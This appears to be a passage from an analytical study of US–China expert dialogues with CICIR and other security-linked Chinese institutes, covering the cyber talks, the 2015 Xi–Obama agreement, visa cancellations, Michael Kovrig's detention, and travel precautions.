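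Much of the article follows official policy. Liu praises the Foreign Ministry's papers on nuclear weapons and calls three-way disarmament talks with the United States and Russia unfair. He blames Washington for cancelling official dialogues, although, according to the translation, China itself had suspended talks that July over arms sales to Taiwan. But he also argues openly that China could threaten the United States with destruction on a much larger scale and that this would improve stability, which is blunter than Beijing's usual statement that it keeps its nuclear forces to the minimum it needs. The article gives some support to the idea that trusted researchers can speak more freely, but it is only one text, Chinese editors approved it, and Liu may have spoken differently in Shanghai.

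Meetings between university scholars are not a clean comparison either. In July 2023 ten American academics and think-tank experts spent three days at Peking University with 12 Chinese scholars. Scott Rozelle, a Stanford economist, said the two groups "immediately bonded", according to SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies China's economy. But they were discussing the state of academic exchange, which worried both sides and involved few secrets. A CICIR researcher might have been just as relaxed on that subject, and a professor might have been as stiff as a CICIR researcher when discussing cyber attacks.

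Chinese delegates in India also tend to present set narratives, according to Jargad, who interviewed Indian and Chinese experts. Her conclusion applies to visitors from several kinds of institute, including CICIR, so it does not resolve whether security ties affected what participants could say.

The evidence does not show that CICIR researchers were consistently franker or more guarded than other Chinese experts. They were probably more restricted on hacking and espionage, because their own ministry was involved. They may have had somewhat more room on diplomacy and nuclear strategy, since the leadership was one of their readers. Western accounts are also biased, because foreign participants tend to treat disagreement with Beijing as candour, so they may overrate the candour of an officer posing as a reformist and underrate that of an analyst who sincerely supports the government.

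### What Americans held back

American participants also had reasons for caution. Some had held security clearances and had a legal duty to protect what they had learned. This could limit discussion, as in the 2017 argument over identifying hackers. An American official could say that the United States was able to trace attacks, but proving it might have meant revealing the methods to China's security services. The Chinese participants could then keep saying that attribution was impossible.

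Many of the analysts interviewed for the Hoover Institution's chapter worried that exchanges had become one-way, with Americans supplying information that their Chinese counterparts took back to Beijing. Some Chinese visitors arrived with what looked like lists of questions from officials, especially before a summit. Two of the 17 analysts did not host meetings with Chinese visitors, though they attended meetings hosted by others. The analysts did not say that they had withheld particular facts, and they were concerned about Chinese visitors in general, not only those from CICIR.

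An essay published on Aisixiang, a Chinese website for scholarly writing, argued against American visa restrictions on Chinese scholars, about thirty of whom had reportedly had visas cancelled or put under review. It accepted that some scholars report to the government after their trips, but said that some American experts do the same. It also argued that visitors heard almost nothing secret, because American officials and experts knew what they were allowed to say. Since the essay opposed the restrictions, it may have understated what Chinese visitors learned.

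Liu's article suggests that Americans were sometimes fairly open, even in a dialogue on one of the most sensitive subjects between the two countries. Liu, a CICIR researcher, wrote that American scholars at earlier rounds had said the United States could accept its vulnerability to China, though it would not declare this publicly. He did not name the scholars, who may have wanted Beijing to hear this view.

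Chinese hosts also influenced which Americans attended. They had to get foreign guests approved, and critics of Beijing could be left off the list. Analysts told Hoover that Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, preferred partners who were sympathetic to China's position and excluded some who were not. Fu's centre at Tsinghua has no documented tie to an intelligence service, so this kind of selection does not depend on such a tie.

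Fear of losing access can also affect what foreign scholars say. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Clouded Vision* links restrictions on research in China to self-censorship in specialists' publications and public remarks, and says that people who conduct interviews there need extraordinary caution. Under the 2023 law, Chinese authorities can stop anyone they suspect of espionage, including foreigners, from leaving the country. An American at a dialogue in Beijing might therefore avoid asking a professor a pointed question in front of an MSS researcher, partly to protect the professor, and nobody would learn whether the professor would have answered it.

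## What Western participants learned and how reliable it was

A dialogue with a Chinese institute can give Western participants a clearer account of official positions, a view of disagreements inside the Chinese system, early signs of policy change, and a route for messages to China's leaders. The CSIS–CICIR cyber talks are a good test of all four because several American participants published what they heard and China's later conduct is partly public. The Americans got an accurate account of official positions and learned of real disagreements, though they could rarely say in print which institution held which view. They did not foresee the main policy change of those years, President Xi Jinping's promise in September 2015 that China would not hack companies to steal their secrets.

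The fullest record is *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace* (Harold, Libicki and Cevallos 2016), from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the Defense Department. It draws on more than 30 interviews with academics, think-tank analysts, military officers and officials in Beijing in May 2015. Between them, the two principal investigators had attended all nine rounds of the cyber talks held by then. The report dates the first round to December 2009, which supports the earlier of the two dates given for the start of the series.

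When Harold and colleagues went to Beijing, the United States and China were not holding formal talks on cybersecurity. China had suspended the talks in May 2014, after the United States charged five PLA officers with hacking American companies and a trade union. Harold's team wanted to know how the talks could restart and what concessions each side might trade. They do not name their interviewees or the institutes where they worked, so readers cannot separate the views of CICIR's researchers from those of other experts.

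### Official positions

Harold and colleagues found that neither side's position had changed much over the nine rounds. Chinese participants kept returning to a state's right to control information within its borders and to American dominance of the internet. To explain why they felt dependent, they said that China's credit card and airline booking systems ran on computers in the United States, and they recalled a 2008 Microsoft upgrade that made many Chinese screens go dark.

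*U.S., China Butt Cyber Heads* (Segal 2012) reported that at the June 2012 round the Chinese felt Americans gave too little credit to China's national computer emergency team. Segal also told Lemos that the Chinese government tended to read alarming American press stories about cyber war as official statements, because its own press works that way. Washington could address such a misunderstanding once it knew of it.

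This kind of information was reliable because the speakers had no reason to misstate a position they had come to defend. The Americans could also check it against China's proposals at the United Nations, so they could have learned much of it without travelling. The meetings were more useful for learning how much China cared about each point. One of RAND's interviewees said cyberspace was among Washington's top five concerns in the relationship but probably not among Beijing's top ten.

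Almost none of the interviewees could name anything specific that China wanted in exchange for limiting its hacking of companies. A few suggested that the United States stop paying for software that evades censorship, or let the Chinese telecoms firms Huawei and ZTE sell freely in America. The interviewees showed little interest even in limits on American spying against China, although the leaks by Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, had convinced them that it was extensive. Harold and colleagues thought that the interviewees might have lacked technical expertise or been unwilling to get ahead of official policy. But the answers were also consistent with later events, since Harold and colleagues found no evidence that the United States conceded anything in return for Xi's promise in September.

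An accurate account of China's official position can still mislead a listener about what China will do. James Lewis, a CSIS scholar, told a commission that advises Congress on China that the Foreign Ministry had continued to call for keeping weapons out of space until the day after China tested an anti-satellite weapon (Lewis 2017, in *China's Information Controls, Global Media Influence, and Cyber Warfare Strategy*). He saw the same gap in cyberspace, where China called for a ban on weapons while developing its own.

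### Disagreements inside the Chinese system

Lewis also told the commission that PLA representatives privately accepted that the United States could accurately identify the source of an attack. Four months earlier, at the January 2017 round of the cyber talks, the Chinese side had repeatedly said that this was almost impossible. His remark suggests that some in the military did not believe the Chinese delegations' position. He did not say which officers had said this, how many there were, or whether he had heard it at the CICIR talks.

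Several people interviewed for the RAND study complained that China was bad at tracing attacks, which is different from saying that nobody can do it. The difference matters to a negotiator. If Chinese officials secretly know that tracing works, their denials are a tactic and better evidence will not change them. If they think only the Americans can do it, they will fear an agreement under which China keeps getting caught and the United States does not. In that case, it might help to offer to share tracing methods or set up a neutral body to investigate attacks. Harold and colleagues proposed both, and the Council on Foreign Relations account of the January 2017 round reports some Chinese interest in a neutral body.

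Interviewees also departed from China's flat public denial of commercial espionage. Only one, a senior interviewee, repeated it. Two seemed to admit the practice indirectly, by arguing that Americans exaggerated how much stolen technology had contributed to China's growth. Another senior interviewee argued that spying for national security was worse than spying for commercial gain, the reverse of the American view.

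Harold and colleagues were surprised to hear so few denials. The interviewees may not have believed the denials, or may have seen no point in repeating them to people who had heard them many times. Saying nothing is also safer than contradicting the government. At the CSIS–CICIR meetings, with colleagues from several ministries listening, Chinese participants refused to discuss whether commercial espionage was legitimate. This suggests that interviews outside a delegation were better for learning about doubts, although the two settings also involved different people.

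The Americans learned very little about military operations. At the November 2017 round they asked whether articles by Chinese defence analysts reflected official thinking. According to Segal, the Chinese told them to keep to official documents such as the white paper on military strategy, which gave no guidance on their questions. He thought China was still angry about the charges against the PLA officers. RAND's interviewees had expressed the same anger two and a half years earlier, and one said the United States should beg forgiveness on its knees. The dialogues seem to have conveyed this grievance accurately.

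### Early signs of policy change

On 25 September 2015 Xi and President Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover spying for national security. Harold and colleagues had finished their interviews four months earlier, and most of the people they met had not thought an agreement plausible, likely or particularly necessary. Shortly before the summit, Segal had written for the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American institute, that the two governments had been unable to find common ground on cyber attacks. Harold and colleagues admit that the agreement surprised them and that they knew of no serious commentator in either country who had predicted it.

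The interviews did indicate well how official talks might resume. China formally refused to return while the charges against its officers stood, but some interviewees suggested setting up a new dialogue under another name. Many also hoped that the two presidents would have something to sign in September. Both happened, as the September agreement created a new high-level dialogue on cybercrime. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, records a first round in December 2015 between the US Department of Homeland Security and China's Ministry of Public Security. The interviewees knew how Chinese officials could resume talks without dropping their formal refusal, but not that Xi would accept the main American demand.

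The researchers probably could not have known in May what the leadership would decide in September, because it made that decision under a new threat. In late August the American press reported that Washington was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies, and Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, the Party's security chief, to negotiate before the summit.

Lewis describes a similar case from 2013, when China was the last member of a UN expert group to oppose applying international law to cyberspace. He thinks China dropped its objection because Xi was due to meet Obama the next day. In both cases an approaching summit would have been a better guide to China's behaviour than anything its experts had said.

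Harold and colleagues later thought that one clue to the coming change had been that none of their interviewees defended commercial espionage. The clue is weak, because people who expected nothing to change could also have avoided defending it. The interviewee who preferred it to national security spying also came close to defending it.

It is harder to judge whether China kept the promise. Within weeks, a security company reported new attempts to hack American firms. But Lewis said in May 2017 that China appeared to be keeping the agreement and that commercial espionage against American companies seemed to have fallen. He thought this suited Xi, who wanted to stop PLA units from hacking for extra income and to bring intelligence collection under his own control. There was also some practical cooperation. In January 2017 Chinese participants told Segal that an official email channel, which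 had taken almost nine months to set up, had handled more than 2,000 incidents, mostly involving networks of hijacked computers, counterfeit websites and security flaws.

By November 2017 Segal was reporting that Chinese hackers had begun to target technologies with both civilian and military uses, which the agreement might not cover. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men with hacking companies around the world in association with the MSS's Tianjin bureau, and American officials called this a breach of the 2015 promise. Harold and colleagues had noted in early 2016 that some observers thought the MSS was taking over commercial hacking from the military. If so, the ministry that owned CICIR was carrying out the kind of hacking that the Americans had come to CICIR to complain about. There is no evidence that CICIR's participants knew this.

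On attacks against power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure, Harold and colleagues tested a proposal of their own in three parts:

- Neither country would attack the other's critical infrastructure.
- Neither would spy on it, because hackers who get into a power grid to study it can also use that access to shut it down.
- Both would accept a way of establishing who had broken the rules, with American help for China in tracing attacks.

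Interviewees from universities, think tanks, the military and the government all welcomed a ban on attacks and reacted well to the offer of help with tracing. They were less comfortable with a ban on spying. They understood the argument for it and did not reject it, but most would not explicitly agree.

In July 2015 China signed a UN report that urged states not to attack each other's critical infrastructure, so the interviewees had described its diplomatic position correctly. Two years later Lewis judged that such attacks did not appear central to Chinese military planning. But in February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States so they could disrupt them in a crisis. China denies this. If the agencies are right, the interviewees' hesitation about banning spying was more informative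 than their enthusiasm for banning attacks.

One signal from the dialogue proved reliable. The UN expert group had failed to agree on a report in June 2017, and at the November round Chinese speakers suggested ways to continue its work, including a new forum open to more countries. Segal thought an open forum would be unworkable. In December 2018 the General Assembly adopted a Russian proposal to create a working group open to all member states. The Chinese speakers were probably free to discuss diplomatic procedure, and China had no reason to hide its preference.

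### A route to China's leaders

According to Harold and colleagues, China proposed the cyber talks in 2009 in response to growing American complaints about hacking. Their interviewees still saw such talks more as a way to calm American irritation than to achieve anything specific. The Americans had different aims but could use the same channel. If CICIR had its own route to the top leadership, as Lee reported, what the Americans said in Beijing might reach people whom American diplomats seldom met.

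The best evidence for that route is the internal CICIR report that Reuters' *Internal Chinese report warns Beijing faces Tiananmen-like global backlash over virus* (2020) disclosed in May 2020. The MSS presented the report to Xi and other leaders in early April. It concluded that hostility to China was at its highest since the Tiananmen killings of 1989 and that the United States was leading it. It advised the leadership to prepare, in the worst case, for armed confrontation between the two countries. Another version of the story, Reuters' *Beijing faces Tiananmen-like global backlash over virus*, adds that the agency had not seen the report and relied on people with direct knowledge of its findings. These anonymous sources may have had their own reasons for describing it to a foreign news agency.

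If the account is accurate, CICIR could get a written assessment to Xi through the ministry and was willing to give him bad news. An American who told CICIR's researchers that opinion in Washington was hardening could therefore expect them to understand the point and perhaps pass it on. But a remark meant to persuade China to change its behaviour might reach the leaders in an internal report as evidence that China should prepare for a conflict.

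Reuters does not say whether the report drew on conversations with foreigners. If CICIR's researchers were playing down the danger in talks with foreigners that April while warning Xi of war, visitors would have good reason to discount their reassurances. No account of a CICIR dialogue from those weeks is publicly known, so what the researchers told foreigners cannot be compared with the report.

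American participants also could not tell whether their messages reached the Chinese government. At the November 2017 round, the American side expressed concern about "backsliding" on the 2015 agreement and asked China to respect its spirit as well as its letter. Segal took this as a mild warning and heard no Chinese response. The Chinese participants may or may not have reported the message to officials. When a government delivers a warning through its embassy, it at least knows which ministry received it.

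A joint publication is easier to verify. Segal and Tang Lan, a deputy director at CICIR, wrote together that the 2015 agreement was a significant symbolic step but that trust would depend on carrying it out. Tang had publicly accepted that China's conduct would be the test. Her statement did not commit the ministry to anything, but both governments could read exactly what she had said.

### How much to believe an insider

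Suppose an American listener wants to know whether China will accept a limit on some kind of cyber operation, and before the meeting she puts the chance at, say, 30 per cent. How much she should change that estimate depends on how much more likely she would be to hear what she hears if China were going to accept than if it were not.

A Western participant might think there is a 30 per cent chance that China will accept a proposed limit. A Chinese participant then tells her that China takes the problem seriously and is open to an agreement. Chinese participants often say such things whatever their government intends, so she would hear this 60 per cent of the time if China were going to accept the limit and 40 per cent of the time if it were not. Out of 100 such situations, she would hear it in 18 of the 30 in which China accepts and 28 of the 70 in which China refuses. China therefore accepts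 in 18 of the 46 situations in which she hears the assurance, or 39 per cent, which is only nine points above her original estimate.

Now suppose the participant says something that could get him into trouble if it were untrue, such as admitting that his own ministry opposes the limit but that the leadership has overruled it. She would hear this 50 per cent of the time if China were going to accept and 10 per cent if it were not. Out of 100 cases, she would hear it in 15 where China accepts and 7 where it refuses, which raises her estimate to 68 per cent.

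| What the listener hears | Chance of hearing it if China will accept | Chance of hearing it if China will refuse | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine assurance | 60% | 40% | 39% |
| Statement that is costly to the speaker | 50% | 10% | 68% |
| The same statement, which superiors may have arranged | 50% | 40% | 35% |

The last row shows why an institute's tie to the MSS can matter so much. A researcher inside the ministry may see documents that a professor never sees, so his hint is more likely to rest on knowledge. But his superiors may also have arranged the remark, for example to make Washington delay sanctions. If the listener thinks they would do this fairly often even when China was going to refuse, she has to raise the 10 per cent to 40. The remark then moves her estimate only to 35 per cent, a smaller change than the routine assurance produced.

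Repetition can mislead her in the same way. Three routine assurances from people who had formed their views independently would raise her estimate from 30 to 59 per cent. If all three were following one instruction, they amount to a single assurance, and her estimate should rise only to 39 per cent. The Chinese delegation's repeated claims in January 2017 that nobody can trace a cyber attack should therefore count for little more than one such claim.

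A listener also has to work out whether a statement could really harm the speaker or Beijing. The China Reform Forum's officers were probably in little danger when they talked about democracy. The PLA representatives who told Lewis that the United States could trace attacks are more believable, because their admission weakened China's main defence against American accusations and it is hard to see what Beijing would have gained by arranging it.

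Harold and colleagues asked how China would react if a neighbour hacked a state media outlet and destroyed its computers. A typical answer was that a cyber attack is not a physical attack and does not justify a hostile response in peacetime. They noted that if China ever wanted to retaliate, it might have to abandon positions it had taken on this subject, with some harm to itself. If China stated such a position publicly, it would be some evidence of restraint, because other countries could quote it back to Beijing. The same words from an unnamed interviewee committed China to almost nothing, since the government could say he spoke only for himself.

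## How Western participants and governments weighed access against risk

Few of the Western officials and scholars who argued about CICIR denied its tie to the MSS, but they disagreed about whether to stay away, attend with precautions, or value the contact more because of it. Governments did not settle on one answer either. Until 2019, the US Defense Department paid for nuclear talks with a partner tied to Chinese military intelligence. By then the FBI was already cancelling the visas of Chinese scholars whose institutes had weaker ties or no documented ties.

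### Reasons to talk

Institutes close to the security services can often provide access that others cannot. The Grandview Institution, a Beijing think tank that describes itself as independent, is a recent example. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute found that several of Grandview's senior staff had current or past links to the MSS or military intelligence, and one of Grandview's senior fellows is also an assistant to CICIR's president. Bethany Allen, the Australian institute's head of China investigations, said such links were not normal for an unofficial think tank. She also remarked on Grandview's success in arranging meetings between foreign delegations and senior Chinese officials. The links may partly explain that success.

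Jonathan Powell, later Britain's national security adviser, met experts from the Grandview Institution at least four times while he ran a British charity that mediates in conflicts. When the press revealed this in late 2025, British officials replied that people who work with Beijing know that Grandview is an intermediary for the Chinese government. One of them said that nobody could seriously expect to engage with China while avoiding people close to the Party. Grandview's links to the Chinese army still led to a request for parliamentary scrutiny and a heated British debate, according to Intelligence Online's *Grandview Institution, un "nouveau type" de think-tank dans l'orbite de l'APL* (2026). Grandview also receives many prominent guests from France and Brussels, according to Intelligence Online's *Dominique de Villepin, diplomates, Europe* (2026).

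A second argument is that it helps if Chinese intelligence hears accurate views. David Santoro, who co-organised the American side of the nuclear dialogue, and Robert Gromoll, a retired State Department official who took part, make a version of this argument in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (2020). Chinese experts disliked the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, Washington's statement of its nuclear policy, and Santoro and Gromoll thought it vital to explain why the United States wanted low-yield weapons. By that reasoning, a note-taker from a military institute is useful because he may carry the explanation to the people who plan China's forces.

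Others stressed that the ties were known, so visitors could plan for them. Larry Wortzel, a former US military intelligence officer, told The Washington Times (2011) that CICIR's activities did not worry him much. He found its staff professional and easier to work with than their Russian or Vietnamese counterparts, since they accepted that both sides needed information. He said they did not discuss internal matters but gave good background and explained the reasons behind Party decisions.

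### Reasons to stay away

John Tkacik, a former State Department intelligence official, told the same newspaper that Americans were not in fact accounting for CICIR's security-service tie, and that universities and think tanks took its researchers at face value. He said the institute gave foreign academics and journalists off-the-record insights to shape how they saw Chinese policy, especially China's support for countries such as North Korea and Iran. He also claimed that CICIR researchers abroad were required to collect intelligence, sometimes clandestinely, but the article gives no example.

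The article offers a weak example of influence. In December 2009 Yang Mingjie, then a CICIR vice president, told American diplomats that large US nuclear cuts would put pressure on China to be more open about its own forces and to slow their growth. Any Chinese arms-control expert might have made this argument, and the article does not show that it changed American policy. The embassy's reporting is a better reason for concern. More than 100 leaked cables mention CICIR, and some did not identify it as affiliated with the MSS. An official in Washington who read only that Chinese "academics" expected something would not have known to discount it.

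Critics also object that distinguished visitors give an institute respectability. *How Obama's DNI Became a CCP Sellout*, a partisan attack by Winters from October 2026, applies this objection to Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former director of national intelligence. In December 2017 Blair led American experts to a maritime-security dialogue that the military-linked friendship association helped to organise. The association's announcement named Blair and mentioned his former intelligence post. The delegation included well-informed specialists such as Susan Shirk and Taylor Fravel, and nothing in the account shows that anyone revealed a secret. But the association was able to advertise Blair's name, and CICIR gained in a similar way when NTI put Yuan Peng on its board without mentioning the MSS.

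The objection about profiling is harder to act on, because avoiding CICIR would not prevent profiling. A Chinese visitor told an analyst interviewed by the Hoover Institution that China's Foreign Ministry had staff who followed the work of about twenty leading American China specialists. Another Chinese scholar said someone writes a report after every meeting with an American expert. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, said openly that she hoped some participants in one of her projects would enter the American government, because otherwise the project would not have been worth much.

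Influence probably works best on visitors who do not specialise in China. One analyst told Hoover that in the Sanya Initiative, a dialogue between retired American and Chinese officers, the Americans thought they were being tough when they were not, and that he had to argue them out of positions. Wortzel had studied the Chinese military for years, so he could judge what CICIR left out. A retired general on his first visit to Beijing would find that much harder.

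### Organisers who accepted the tie

The nuclear dialogue that began in 2004 is the longest documented test of these arguments. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that counters weapons of mass destruction, paid for almost all of it. The Chinese partners were CFISS, whose links to military intelligence Shambaugh had described in 2002, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, which works under the Foreign Ministry. Delegations usually met twice a year, once in Beijing and once in Hawaii.

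Santoro and Gromoll write that the two sides took three to five years to build confidence. Chinese delegates brought prepared talking points to the early rounds, especially on Taiwan, but from the late 2000s they regularly disagreed with one another in front of the Americans. Officers of China's missile forces did not attend at first, then sat along the back wall and rarely spoke, and eventually sat at the table and presented papers on strategy. Americans had few other chances to hear these officers, and a partner close to the army could presumably bring them more easily than a university could.

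The two men concede that the United States gave away much more information than it received. Most of it was already in public American documents, while China publishes almost nothing comparable. They conclude that both sides benefited, because the information the United States received was rarer. This is partly an organiser's judgement of his own project, and the same Pentagon agency sponsored the review. But the exchange they describe is plausible, and it does not depend on Chinese participants being independent of the army.

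They also acknowledge the main failure. Washington wanted the dialogue to lead to official nuclear talks, and it never did. After many American requests, Chinese participants began to argue that official talks were unnecessary because the unofficial ones were going so well. The Americans warned that this reasoning could end the dialogue. With only unofficial talks, Beijing could learn what it wanted about American policy without having to answer for its own. Critics of CICIR rarely mention this risk, though it may have harmed Washington more than any leak.

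The American side suspended the dialogue in 2019 because Beijing still refused official talks, the Chinese hosts had failed to hold the Beijing rounds of 2018 and 2019, and the delegates they sent to Hawaii had become less senior. Santoro and Gromoll do not mention espionage or CFISS's military links among the reasons.

Other organisers kept working with CFISS. In October 2025 the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations held its 15th annual security dialogue with the foundation in Guizhou province, covering Taiwan, cybersecurity and contacts between the two militaries. The American participants then had meetings that few private scholars could arrange for themselves, with a vice foreign minister, a deputy head of the Party's International Department, and representatives of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. They met the American ambassador at the end of the trip.

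Harvard chose CIISS, the other institute with a link to military intelligence, for talks on cyber conflict. In April 2019 twenty former officials and officers, technology executives and academics met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, according to the Belfer Center's *U.S.-China Cybersecurity Group Explores Mutual Interests, Goals*. They worked through a hypothetical third-party attack on critical infrastructure. Ash Carter, the center's director and a former defense secretary, argued that without dialogue the two countries could stumble into a conflict. Harvard paid for the meeting with its own funds.

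NTI's Chinese partner in its nuclear security dialogue, the arms control association, has no documented tie to the security services. In January 2024 NTI's experts met the association near Beijing, their first meeting in person since the pandemic. Civilian agencies and laboratories are largely responsible for preventing the theft of nuclear material, so NTI may have given up little by working with a Foreign Ministry body. A dialogue on how China's missile forces would behave in a crisis would lose more by using such a partner.

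### Vice President Biden and Cui Liru

On 20 August 2011 Vice President Joe Biden met five Chinese think-tank experts, including Cui Liru, the president of CICIR, at the American embassy in Beijing. His official schedule listed the meeting as a round-table discussion with academics. The Open Source Center finished its profile of CICIR five days after the meeting, and in late September The Washington Times used the leaked profile to criticise the meeting. Neither Biden's spokesman nor the Chinese embassy answered the newspaper's questions.

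The newspaper described Cui as a longtime MSS officer who ran CICIR under cover. Its evidence was thin. Cui had served as a first secretary at China's mission to the United Nations, a post that unnamed specialists said normally went to MSS officers. The article also cited Shambaugh's remark about the intelligence careers of CICIR's leaders, but Shambaugh wrote it before Cui became president. If CICIR was a bureau of the ministry, Cui was its head, and "cover" is a misleading word for his job.

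The criticism of the schedule is fair, because the word "academics" hid what some American officials already knew about CICIR. The criticism of the meeting itself is weaker, because it took place in the embassy and Biden, who had his own staff, could expect whatever he told Cui to reach China's leaders, which may have been useful. The article doesn't report what the two men discussed, so readers can't tell from it whether Biden gained or lost anything.

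He was also following a common practice. Cui had met David Gompert, a former acting director of national intelligence, in December 2010 to talk about space and cybersecurity. American officials told the newspaper that the CIA paid consultants to visit CICIR each year, and that some of CICIR's disinformation had reportedly ended up in its intelligence products. If that is true, the agency best equipped to judge the risk thought the visits worthwhile but was still sometimes misled.

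### The visa cancellations of 2018 and 2019

The FBI tried to keep suspected intelligence collectors out of the country. Perlez (2019), in *FBI Bars Some China Scholars From Visiting the U.S. Over Spying Fears*, reported that Washington had cancelled or begun reviewing the visas of as many as 30 Chinese social scientists and heads of institutes over the previous year, according to Chinese academics and their American colleagues. The FBI would neither confirm nor deny any investigation. The State Department said that American law enforcement believed Chinese intelligence services were increasingly using visiting scholars to target Americans, but it would not discuss particular cases.

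The best-documented case is that of Zhu Feng, who heads an institute on the South China Sea at Nanjing University. In January 2018 FBI agents questioned him when he landed in Los Angeles on his way to a conference in San Diego. They asked whether he had worked with the PLA or the Foreign Ministry, and which of his colleagues were close to Chinese intelligence. According to Zhu, they said they would regard him as unfriendly to the United States if he did not cooperate. He denied working with the military and declined to cooperate. As he was boarding his flight home, two agents took his passport and crossed out his ten-year visa.

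Zhu had contacts that could interest a counterintelligence service. He told Perlez that he cooperated with the Foreign Ministry's policy planning department and with a group that the friendship association oversees. That group helped him organise a security conference in China, which Dennis Blair, a former head of American intelligence, attended with retired Chinese generals. Blair evidently considered such events worth attending, while the FBI seems to have counted similar contacts against Zhu.

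Wang Wen, who heads a financial studies institute at Renmin University, lost his visa after attending a conference at the Carter Center in Atlanta. He could have applied for a single-entry visa, but the form asked for his addresses, telephone numbers and travel history over 15 years, and he refused. Wu Baiyi, the director of American studies at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, spoke to FBI agents during an event at the Carter Center in January 2019 and later lost his visa too.

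Lü Xiang, another CASS scholar, had spent six months at CSIS in Washington. He told Global Times for *Visa cancellations absurd* (2019) that the embassy cancelled his visa 15 days after his last trip. An unnamed scholar told the paper that agents had tried inducements and threats before his visa was cancelled. Global Times is a nationalist tabloid owned by the Party, and it published the interviews to embarrass Washington, but they match Perlez's findings on the main points.

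None of the named scholars worked for CICIR. Their universities and CASS's American studies institute have no documented tie to an intelligence service. The FBI may have had secret evidence about individuals, and a scholar at an ordinary university can still report to the MSS. But if agents offered to leave a visa alone in return for information, as Zhu and the unnamed scholar suggested, the purpose was partly to recruit sources. In that case, the choice of targets would be weak evidence of who was dangerous.

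Susan Shirk, who chairs a China centre at the University of California San Diego, objected that the affected scholars understood the United States unusually well and wanted good relations with it. She said Washington was alienating some of its best friends in China. Other American researchers supported a harder line because China had refused visas to its critics for decades while Chinese scholars travelled freely in the United States. Some of the analysts Hoover interviewed in 2018 wanted to cut contacts until Chinese institutions became as open as American ones, while others feared that Washington would overreact and that suspicion would fall on Chinese Americans.

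China appeared to retaliate within months. Michael Pillsbury, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute who had advised President Trump, applied on 22 March 2019 for a visa to attend a conference in Beijing and did not receive one in time. He had visited China more than 50 times without being refused a visa. Wong and Buckley report in *U.S. Scholar Who Advises Trump Says China Blocked His Visa Application* that when he complained, a Party official he knew referred him to the *New York Times* report on the FBI. The newspaper published that report on the Sunday of the conference, so any retaliation would have been for the cancellations rather than the publicity. Pillsbury thought the trade dispute might also have played a part. He said that Wendy Cutler, a former American trade official, had failed to get a visa for the same event.

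The effect on exchanges is difficult to measure. Global Times claimed, without giving a source, that Washington had blocked or harassed more than 280 Chinese scholars, and no one has published a count of the meetings that organisers cancelled. The effect on individual scholars is clearer. Wang told Perlez that he did not want to visit America in the coming years, and scholars with single-entry visas needed a new review for each trip. Hoover recommended that an American delegation cancel its trip if China refused a visa to any member, because otherwise Beijing could choose who took part. If Chinese institutes applied the same rule to Washington, one visa refusal by either government would be enough to stop a dialogue.

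### Kovrig, and the danger to Chinese scholars

Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat, worked on north-east Asia for the International Crisis Group, a non-profit that tries to prevent wars. Officers of the MSS's Beijing bureau detained him on the night of 10 December 2018, according to Crisis Group's *Detention of Michael Kovrig* (2018). Days earlier, Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, a senior executive of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States. China accused Kovrig of espionage and held him for more than 1,000 days. CTV News' *They're never going to see me cry* reports that many people saw the detention of Kovrig and the Canadian businessman Michael Spavor on the same day as retaliation for Meng's arrest.

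Kovrig had followed the usual advice for dealing with Chinese institutions. According to the Crisis Group, he worked openly, met officials, appeared on Chinese television and attended conferences at the invitation of Chinese organisations. This did not protect him, probably because he was arrested over events in Canada and not over anything he had said in Beijing. ChinaFile noted that week that China's Foreign Ministry had also suggested he might have broken the law on foreign non-governmental organisations. That law could cover much of a visiting analyst's work, which gave the authorities a ready justification.

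Leaders of American think tanks and former officials warned in a joint statement, which the Crisis Group published, that Kovrig's arrest would deter people who wanted better relations. The signatories included Antony Blinken and William Burns, who later became secretary of state and director of the CIA. Wong and Buckley found in 2019 that some researchers and former officials had grown wary of visiting. Kovrig's case also weakens the argument that visitors can plan for an institute's known ties to the security services. A visitor to CICIR can decide in advance what not to say, but the ministry that owns CICIR can still detain her for reasons that have nothing to do with the meeting.

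Chinese participants run a greater risk, because the same ministry can question them when they go home. Zhu told Perlez that he could not turn away a national security officer who came to his office. If FBI agents question such a scholar abroad about his colleagues, he may have to explain the conversation in China, whether or not he answered.

The MSS has also encouraged suspicion of foreign academics. In May 2025 it warned the public that foreign spies may pose as scholars, journalists or NGO staff (Du, *China's Ministry of State Security reminds the public of potential espionage*, 2025). In June 2026 it added that foreign agencies were using paid research tasks to recruit people online (Global Times, *Foreign espionage agencies recruit individuals in China through paid photography, research tasks*, 2026). An American scholar who innocently offers a Chinese colleague a fee for a paper could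 therefore put the colleague in danger.

### Precautions

Organisers who decide to go ahead usually begin with a briefing. Before each round of the nuclear dialogue, State and Defense officials discussed timing, substance and American messages with the organisers, and they heard afterwards what had happened. Private think tanks often have no such regular briefings, and one analyst Hoover interviewed complained that the American side lacked serious training. A useful briefing would at least tell participants which Chinese institutes belong to an intelligence service and which merely answer to a ministry, since most visitors from outside the field cannot be expected to know.

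Electronic devices are the most obvious weakness. *Sicherheit auf Geschäftsreisen*, a travel leaflet from Germany's domestic intelligence service, the Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz, warns that Chinese security services use smartphone apps to scan travellers' phones for particular words, and that firms such as the owners of WeChat must cooperate with the authorities. The simplest precaution is to take a phone or laptop that has never held old messages or files, and not to connect it to the office network afterwards. The version of the leaflet from Saxony's Verfassungsschutz ends with questions for the journey home about whether the traveller made new contacts, received gifts, came under pressure or had devices checked. One of Hoover's interviewees believed that Chinese services bugged Americans' hotel rooms, in which case a clean phone would not keep conversations there private.

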